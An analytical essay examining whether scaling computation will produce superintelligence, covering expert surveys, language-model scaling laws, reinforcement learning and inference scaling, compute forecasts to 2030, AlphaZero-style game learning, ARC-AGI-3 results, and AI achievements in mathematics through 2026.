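The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed the field for a report it published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, most of whom worked at universities, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. This result counts against the claim that extra computation alone will produce superintelligence, although the survey is too old to reflect the systems of 2026. The result is often quoted as a vote against superintelligence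 in general, but the question covered only current approaches, and someone could think those insufficient and still expect a new method to succeed within ten years.

AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in late 2023, with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Its results depend heavily on the wording of the questions. The combined answers gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give an even chance that they could do every *occupation* until 2116. Because an occupation is made up of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first. The 69-year gap suggests that most respondents had no settled view, so neither date is very reliable.

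In the same survey, researchers assessed an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years once AI does nearly all research and development. More than half gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. This is not a strong endorsement, because people who have not thought much about a question often choose the middle option, but it does show that the idea is not confined to executives and science fiction. Progress at ten times today's speed would be startling, but it is still far less than what "AI god" implies.

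If Hogarth replaced "God-like AI" with "superintelligence" in his essay and added a precise definition and a date, Marcus could no longer say that nobody knew what the claim meant, and comparisons with religion would be much less convincing. Kersting would still distrust companies that repeated the claim, and O'Sullivan would still want governments to deal with the warehouses first. None of these objections makes superintelligence less likely. The doubts of the 76% about today's methods do count against the forecast, whether or not anyone uses the word "god".

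## How much capability each further increase in computation buys

Most respondents to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's survey doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. Researchers have measured precisely how scaling affects a model's error at predicting text. The error keeps falling, but each further reduction takes far more computation than the last. People disagree about how much that matters, because a small fall in error can bring a large gain in ability.

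### The scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Researchers measure its error with the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When they divided the computation well between a larger model and more text, the loss followed a simple formula:

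L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. Ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the computation.

The formula cannot hold forever, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged, because it would eventually take the loss to zero. Even a perfect reader cannot be sure which word follows "My favourite colour is". Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore included a floor:

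L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow at the same rate. For ten times the computation, Kaplan's team had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. To test their rule, Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, over 7 percentage points better than Gopher.

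However, their formula contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected values are about 1.82 for E, 0.35 for α and 0.37 for β. These values imply that the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.18) if a developer divides the computation in the best way. Ten times the computation cuts that part of the loss by about 34%, and about 49 times the computation halves it. The million-fold figure applies to the total loss in Kaplan's formula, which has no floor.

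The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97, only 0.16 above the floor. Ten times the computation would cut the part above the floor by 34%, to 0.10, but the total loss by less than 3%, to 1.92. The typical probability given to the right token would rise from 13.9% to 14.6%, and unlimited computation and text would raise it only to 16.2%.

These numbers are less certain than they look. The standard error of the floor is 0.03, about a fifth of the gap between Chinchilla and the floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a scaling law is a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one range of experiments to another.

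### Small falls in error and large gains in ability

The sentence "The product of 37 and 43 is 1,591" shows why average error can be misleading. A model that knows English grammar can predict most of the sentence, but it has to multiply to predict the last number. Learning to multiply would raise the model's score on an arithmetic test from almost zero to nearly perfect, but it would barely change the model's average error, because so few tokens in ordinary text depend on multiplication.

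Something similar seems to have happened with the GPT models. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), which presents an argument by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, says training compute grew about 70-fold at each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI's rough figure is 100-fold. By Kaplan's formula, a 70-fold increase should cut the loss by only about 19%, yet users could easily see the difference between one model and the next.

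The length of the task matters too. Tremlett and Ord (2026), in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, summarise a simple model in which an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Suppose an agent completes 70-minute tasks half the time, and a better version halves its failure rate:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing per minute | 0.99% | 0.49% |
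| Score on 10-minute tasks | 91% | 95% |
| Score on 7-hour tasks | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Task length with a 50% success rate | 70 minutes | 140 minutes |

On a benchmark of ten-minute tasks, progress would seem to have nearly stopped, while on one of seven-hour tasks, scores would rise eightfold. The model behind these figures is simplified. It assumes that the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, and Ord now finds it fairly convincing that the risk declines. But the choice of measure can still make progress look slow or fast, even when people agree on what the AI can do.

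Someone deciding whether to give an AI a week's work should care most about how long a task it can finish. The table doesn't show how much computation it takes to halve the failure rate, and this can't be worked out from the scaling laws, because they predict error on text.

### Ord and Sutskever on the limits of scaling

Ord concludes that the scaling laws show "poor but predictable scaling". He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so by Kaplan's formula the computation required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely consider a method practical if the computation it needs grows faster than about the third power of what they want from it.

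Toby Ord has sometimes overstated how much computation it takes to reduce error. In *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, he says that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much computation. If "remaining" means the error above the floor, the corrected Chinchilla formula gives a figure of 49. He also notes that the loss in Hoffmann's paper falls more slowly than a power law predicts, and takes this as a sign of even worse scaling. But a floor would produce the same slowdown even if the error above it kept following a power law. His broader argument still holds, because at 49 times the computation per halving, four halvings would take nearly 6 million times as much.

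Ord accepts that AI has improved quickly. He thinks companies could afford such poor returns because they started with small budgets that had a lot of room to grow. The benefits might also grow faster than accuracy, especially if AI becomes good enough to replace much human labour. In February 2026 he wrote in the discussion thread that the boost AI gets from scaling would probably shrink by about half, with appreciable slowing in 2027 and later. He left open the possibility that companies would find a new way to use computation when the current ones ran out.

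Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, reached a similar conclusion. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an age of research. He said another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but he didn't believe it would transform everything. By the formulas above, such an increase would cut the total loss by about 21% and the loss above the floor by about 56%.

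One of Sutskever's reasons is that the supply of text is finite. The other, which he considers more fundamental, is that models generalise much worse than people do. He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. A second student practises for 100 hours and does very well, and Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career.

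Sutskever's doubts deserve serious consideration because he helped to start the age of scaling, although his new company is betting on research and would benefit if he were right. He does not measure what a hundredfold increase in computation would do, and larger models might generalise better.

In 2026, Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it is about five times as large. He thinks an unusually big increase in training compute may explain why Mythos seemed ahead of the trend on programming tasks. If so, adding compute still made models more capable in 2026. But this is one model, and Todd thinks its lead could also be a fluke.

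### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Since late 2024, companies have relied heavily on two other uses of computation. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. The other is letting the finished model think for longer before it replies. Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that these methods took over when the growth of ordinary text-prediction training stalled.

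OpenAI published two graphs when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. They plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, against computation. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reads them as follows:

- A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%.
- A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much.

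He found a similar slope for longer thinking in one of Anthropic's models, and in several OpenAI models on the ARC puzzles. The scores of o1 and its successor o3 rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning during training increased 10,000-fold, which supports his second estimate.

These returns look much better than those for text prediction. Raising the success rate from 20% to 80% cuts the failure rate from 80% to 20%, which is two halvings, and each took only about ten times the inference compute. The returns can be worse near the top of a test. On ARC, for example, giving o3 172 times as much computation only cut its failure rate by about half.

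Scaling up reinforcement learning was also inexpensive at first, because companies had spent so little on it. Ord gives an example in which it accounts for 1% of a model's initial training cost. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold then raises the total cost by only about 9%. But xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much computation for reinforcement learning as for text prediction. A tenfold increase from that level makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive.

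Ord estimates that the computation used for reinforcement learning would have to grow a million-fold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres and using five years of the world's electricity. The estimate combines several rough comparisons and could easily be wrong by a large factor, but it does show why companies cannot repeat the cheap increases of 2024 and 2025 many more times.

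Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes two parts of the argument. It points out that OpenAI's original graphs contain only a few data points and that OpenAI removed the numbers from their horizontal axis. In other, much smaller experiments, a better training method more than doubled the slope. If that carried over to the largest models, going from 20% to 80% might take 100 times as much reinforcement learning instead of 10,000 times.

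The other dispute is over cost. A company pays to train a model once, but pays for longer thinking every time someone uses it. Epoch AI replies that the price of a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million tokens for a similar score. Each token cost more, but the total cost was about a third as much, equivalent to a fivefold fall in a year. At that rate, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $2,000 in two years. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models, which can be less reliable in other work.

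A large computing bill can still represent good returns. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that an AI naturally uses more tokens on a longer task, just as a person takes more hours. If its cost stays at the same fraction of a human's wages, the AI is as good a deal on long tasks as on short ones. In a comment on the post, Ord says that returns can be even better at first, with the length of task growing about as the fifth power of computation, so that doubling the computation would allow tasks about 32 times as long. He agrees with the post that returns get worse as computation increases further.

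Some results are also worth a lot only when they are complete. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility that a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. In that case, the $100,000 query would be worth more than a thousand failed $100 queries, which would cost the same in total.

The gains from these methods are uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that on three of four measures, reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then made progress two to three times as fast. Those three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

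Ord goes further, arguing that longer thinking gives a model more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent. In Bostrom's terms, this would be closer to a gain in speed than in quality. If Ord is right, graphs of score against thinking time are not enough to show that more computation would produce a different kind of mind.

### Better algorithms

Progress also comes from algorithms that make better use of each chip. *The Scaling Paradox* cites Epoch AI estimates, close to those of Genewein and colleagues, that training compute grows about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Together, these increase effective compute about 12-fold a year. A tenfold increase then takes about 11 months, compared with 20 months from additional computation alone.

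The threefold figure is uncertain. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a gain of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. The five- to tenfold figure for the falling price of a given ability includes cheaper chips and savings in running a model, so multiplying it by the other estimates would count some gains twice.

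Ord objects that a threefold saving reduces the computation needed for every improvement, but each further improvement still requires the same proportional increase in computation. A recent change in model design fits his description. In a standard transformer, each token attends to every earlier one, so doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples the computation needed for attention. Epoch AI reports that models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use this full attention in only a quarter of their attention layers. This cuts the computation that grows with the square of the prompt's length by a factor of four, but doubling the prompt still quadruples what is left. The reinforcement learning method with twice the slope is a counterexample, because it makes each further increase in computation improve performance more.

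It is also unclear how much "algorithmic" progress comes from better data. In the comments on a newsletter article by Epoch AI, one reader argued that improvements in data have diminishing returns whereas new designs might not, but was unsure which explained the efficiency of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. Another reader expected AI companies to spend tens of billions of dollars on custom practice problems for office work before they could automate AI research. If most of the gains come from that sort of spending, they are less like free improvements in software, because companies have to keep spending more on data to get them.

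### How many more tenfold steps

About four years remain until the end of 2030. The number of tenfold increases in training compute that companies can fit into them depends on how fast they can keep expanding:

| Yearly growth | Growth in four years | Tenfold steps | Cut in total loss (Kaplan) | Cut in loss above the floor (Besiroglu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 256-fold | 2.4 | 24% | 63% |
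| 3-fold | 81-fold | 1.9 | 20% | 54% |
| 2-fold | 16-fold | 1.2 | 13% | 39% |
| 1.5-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 | 8% | 25% |

The first row continues the recent trend. The last row shows what companies would get if spending stayed flat and a dollar bought 1.5 times as much computation each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate.

Continuing the trend would be very expensive. With chips improving at that rate, spending has to grow about 2.7-fold a year for computation to quadruple each year. A training run that costs $1 billion now would be followed four years later by one that costs about $51 billion. Power is also a problem. If chips do 40% more calculations per unit of energy each year and training runs don't get any longer, a run that draws 200 megawatts today would be followed four years later by one that draws about 13 gigawatts, as much as 13 of the new gigawatt data centres.

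In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest limits. That is 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 used, or four tenfold increases. If training compute has grown fourfold a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about two of those increases have already happened.

Text may also run short, since Hoffmann's rule requires 16 times as much text for 256 times the computation, and Ord and Sutskever both expect high-quality text to run out. Companies can generate synthetic text or use more of the computation for reinforcement learning, but then they can no longer use Hoffmann's formula to predict how much the extra computation will improve their models.

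OpenAI argues that more computation leads to better models, which bring in the revenue to buy still more computation. It has published graphs in which its computing power and revenue both roughly triple each year. Ord doubts that computing power drives revenue so neatly. He thinks it more likely that growing revenue determines how much computation OpenAI can afford. Either way, a company whose revenue triples every year could pay for most of the growth in the table's second row, provided that its customers keep finding new uses for AI.

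Judging by rental prices, the supply of computing power seems to have been tight already in 2026. Todd reports that these prices, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months. Higher prices encourage companies to build more chip factories and data centres, but these take years to finish, and in the meantime developers get less computation for the same money.

If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, by the end of 2030 they would multiply the gain from chips by 81. If training compute also kept growing fourfold a year, effective compute would rise about 20,000-fold, or just over four tenfold steps. With flat spending, it would rise about 400-fold, mostly because of better algorithms.

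## Why computation won at board games

Board games are the clearest example of computation producing skill beyond any human's. An ordinary phone can now beat the world chess champion, and Go programs have become superhuman within days by playing against themselves. This matters for superintelligence because these programs kept improving long after they had nothing left to learn from people. But unusual features of board games made this possible.

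### How AlphaGo and its successors learned

Go was hard for computers because they could not master it by search alone. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead by brute force means checking about 240 trillion sequences. Chess programs could cut their searches short by using hand-written rules to judge a position, but according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing AI, nobody found rules that worked well for Go.

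DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, used neural networks instead. One network proposed promising moves, so the program could ignore most of the others. Another estimated who would win from a given position, so the program did not have to follow every line of play to the end. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate moves from human games, then improved it by having it play against itself, a method called self-play.

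AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games at all. It started with the rules and random moves, and a single network did both jobs. It learned by repeating a cycle:

1. The network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A tree search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
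4. Training brings the network's probabilities closer to the choices the search made, and its estimates closer to the actual results.

The improved network then guides the next round of searches. Each search has to divide its time between moves that look good and moves it has hardly examined. At every position it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, and n is the number of times the search has tried it. N is the total number of tries across all moves from that position, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move with an average of 0.60, a probability of 0.5 and 79 tries scores 0.66. A move with an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.1 and 4 tries scores 0.70, so the search tries it next even though it seems worse so far.

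After training for three days and almost 5 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind then used nearly the same method for AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second. Its opponent Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs, examined 70 million. AlphaZero won their match despite searching almost 900 times fewer positions a second, because the computation used to train it had given it much better judgement.

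This cycle is a small, working example of a system that improves itself, since a better network leads to better searches, which provide better training data. But AlphaZero never changed its own learning method, so it did not do what Good expected of a machine that designs machines.

### Why games suit this method

Chess and Go are bounded tasks, meaning that they have fixed rules, a clear test of success and cheap repeated attempts. Four properties let AlphaZero turn computation into skill:

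- The rules are known, so the search can work out exactly which position follows each move.
- The simulator is perfect. A chess game inside a computer is a real chess game, whereas a simulated car only approximates one on a wet road.
- The result is unambiguous. The program can tell who won without asking a person to judge.
- Games are cheap. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. Someone who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years.

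Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage. A beginner who only plays grandmasters loses every game and learns little about which moves were better than others. AlphaZero's opponent started out as weak as AlphaZero and improved at the same rate.

### What an Elo rating means

The Elo system, which was developed for chess tournaments, turns results into ratings. If one player has a lead of d points over another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

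E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With a rating lead of 400 points, a player's expected score per game, E, is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points, it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The second 400 rating points add only 0.08 to the stronger player's expected score, but they reduce the weaker player's expected total over 100 games from about nine points to one.

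Elo ratings are relative, so adding 1,000 points to everyone would change nothing. They also assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. That assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors, and Go programs turned out to have a similar problem.

### Jones's experiments with Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much playing strength improves with computation. Jones chose Hex, a simple game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own two sides. The board can be any size, so he could make the game harder by changing only the board size. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and played them against one another in hundreds of millions of matches.

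A model started out playing randomly and needed a minimum amount of computation to improve at all. After that, each tenfold increase in training compute raised the best achievable Elo rating by about 500 points, until play was nearly perfect. The Elo formula implies that a model with ten times its opponent's computation should score about 0.95. Jones's rule of thumb is that a model with twice its opponent's computation wins about two-thirds of the time.

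Jones noticed that a simpler game gives the same answer. Suppose each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of computation, and the highest number wins. Someone who draws twice as many numbers as their opponent has a two-thirds chance of holding the highest. Perhaps a Hex program has a pool of strategies that grows with its computation, and the player with the better strategy wins. But he thought the match might be a coincidence.

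Extra computation seems to help much more at board games than at predicting text. Ten times the computation multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent at Hex by about 18, but cuts a language model's total error by only about 11%. The comparison is loose because odds and error are different measures. In both cases, each further improvement of the same proportion takes ten times as much computation as the last.

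Strength grew smoothly, with no sudden jump that would suggest a model had discovered a key idea, though Jones cautioned that this might be specific to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results by Neumann and Gros for Connect Four and Pentago.

Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Jones's program took just under three hours on one graphics card to reach almost perfect play on a 9×9 board. If the same rule held up to 13×13, that board would take about 2,400 times as long, or about 300 days on the same card.

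Jones also found that training could replace search. Each tenfold increase in training allowed a model to play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. A model that needed to examine 512 positions per move could manage with about 34 after ten times the training, and with two or three after 100 times. This surprised him, because he had expected that gaining strength through search would take much less computation. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

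Whether extra computation is better used for training or search depends on how often the program will be used. A program that will play a billion games should have more training, but someone who needs one excellent move can let the program search longer instead.

### Perfect play, handicaps and blind spots

The ratings in Jones's experiments stopped rising at perfect play, which no amount of computation could improve on. In Hex, the player who moves first wins with perfect play, so even a perfect opponent could do little better than split a pair of 9×9 games with a program that had trained for three hours. The limit was higher on larger boards, with each increase in size adding about 500 points to the gap between random and perfect play.

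In chess the limit shows up as draws. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. AlphaZero won 28 of its 100 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. This 64% score corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points. The best programs now draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers of computer championships make them begin with unbalanced openings.

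A strong human can also make up for a large gap in skill with extra pieces. In 2016 the program Komodo beat the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura 2½–1½ after giving him small advantages such as an extra pawn. In 2020 it played the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon without one of its knights and lost 5–1. With equal pieces, Smerdon could have expected to score almost nothing.

Training can increase the handicap a program can overcome. Programmers have since trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, to play with pieces missing, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting a knight down. Even in a position that would lose against perfect play, a program can set problems that a person is likely to get wrong. Outside games, a superintelligent AI might similarly start with a great advantage in planning and a great disadvantage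 in money, machines and legal authority, but chess results don't show how much of one would make up for the other.

More surprisingly, superhuman Go programs can lose to opponents that do not play Go well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes opponents trained specifically to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by leading it into blunders through unfamiliar kinds of play. The same approach worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

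The likely reason is that self-play mostly teaches a program to handle the positions that it and its earlier versions tend to reach, so it can play millions of games and almost never encounter some kinds of position. Elo ratings don't reveal this weakness, because they would rank the players that beat KataGo above KataGo, and therefore above every human professional.

The obvious remedy is to add the missing positions to the training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this with hand-built positions, and also tested repeated rounds of training against new attackers and a different network design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against them, and most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old one. Such a fault should be easy to fix in Go, since the programs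 are extremely strong on average and the only possible attacker is the opponent. KataGo is still far better than people at ordinary Go, but its average strength is a poor guide to how it plays in its worst games.

### Games with hidden rules

AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released a set of simple video games in which players have to discover the rules, including what the keys do and how to win. As the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes, a player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select cells. Each game has several levels, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

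The score rewards players who learn from few attempts. For each completed level it is

(h/a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical successful person needed and a is the number the AI took. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more, and there is a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. A score of 0.50% therefore does not mean that an AI finished one game in 200.

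The foundation says humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed it. Many individuals do less well, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

The best AI score at the release was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later raised the record to 7.8%, and on 24 July ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for another Anthropic model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September. Astra was tested with ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The harness works the same way for every company's models and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to keep.

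Astra also scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condensing long histories. With that harness and reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7%, at a cost of about $23,500. With the Standard harness and maximum effort, it scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,100, so better memory improved its score on this test more than longer thinking did.

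Other harnesses have had equally large effects. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 85.1% on the 25 public games when it worked inside software built for AI agents. The public games are easier than the private ones used for the official scores, and designers can study them in advance. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' doubts about Astra's 99.9% because it depended on proprietary software that rival developers cannot use. Their objection does not affect the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%.

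Special preparation could still explain part of that rise. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of one familiar kind of game before making a move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. These results don't cover Astra, which may have improved more broadly.

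As it played, Astra wrote compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do. When ARC Prize let it run code, Astra built for itself the kind of simulator that AlphaZero's programmers had supplied. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

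The foundation had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. But its 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more if they finished.

ARC Prize considers the result real progress towards general ability but does not claim that Astra is AGI. Players have to work out the rules of these games, but the games share the other advantages of chess. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, each level has a definite way to win, and a failed attempt has almost no consequences. The score also stops at 100%, so it can show that an AI has matched people at learning these games, but not that it has become vastly better than them.

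## Whether success in games carries over to mathematics and experimental science

Other fields have some of the properties that make games easy to learn and lack others. They differ most in how quickly and reliably someone can find out whether an answer is right:

| Field | What settles whether a result is right | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Software that checks every step | Seconds to hours |
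| Programming | Tests, then real use | Seconds to months |
| AI research | Training a model with the change | Hours to months |
| Laboratory science | A physical experiment | Hours to years |
| Social science | A trial, a survey or later events | Weeks to decades |

If quick, reliable checks explain AI's success at games, AI should do best in the fields at the top of the table. Results up to late 2026 mostly fit that pattern, although in mathematics AI went from exam questions to famous unsolved problems faster than many experts expected.

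### Proof as a game

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. Proving a theorem in Lean is like playing a single-player game. The position is what the player still has to prove, the legal moves are valid steps of logic, and the player wins when nothing is left to prove.

Google DeepMind used this similarity to build AlphaProof, which learned to prove statements in Lean with a version of AlphaZero's method. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, and scored one point short of a gold medal.

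Mathematics is harder than Go in some ways. A proof has unlimited possible next steps and may need a definition nobody has thought of. A program learning mathematics also has no opponent that improves as it does, so developers have to collect or generate practice problems of the right difficulty.

Lean also cannot check that a statement is the one people care about. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its AI had solved number 124 on a list of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in about six hours and with a computer-checked proof. The proof was correct, but Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) explains that the AI had solved the easier of two versions of the problem. Erdős had left out a condition in two of his three papers on the problem, and without it the problem followed from a known result and was about as hard as a competition question.

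### From exam questions to open problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems whose answers a computer can check. When the set came out in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the set too easy to be useful. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so even a perfect score would have added nothing to mathematics.

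The first claims that AI had solved open problems were exaggerated. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* quotes Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, calling this "a dramatic misinterpretation". "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

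In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results on long-standing problems. One of them improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in 1,000 or more dimensions. Scientific American reports that the proof depends on an argument that a mathematician named Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, but OpenAI's paper presented the argument as new. The dispute over credit doesn't make the proof wrong, but it means the AI contributed less than it first seemed.

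### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer to each.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that such a breakdown can happen. The example is a vortex that becomes thinner and faster while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI had set an unreleased model to work on every open Millennium Problem and some easier problems. About 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, a similar question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution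 and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. The successful group had about 10,000 agents at a time, and the proof was ready about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at Astra's public price. The 130 billion tokens they used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. At Chan and colleagues' rate of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, those 130 billion tokens equal 260,000 days of work, or more than 1,000 years for someone who works 250 days a year. This is only a rough measure of how much searching went into one proof, because the rate comes from AI research tasks.

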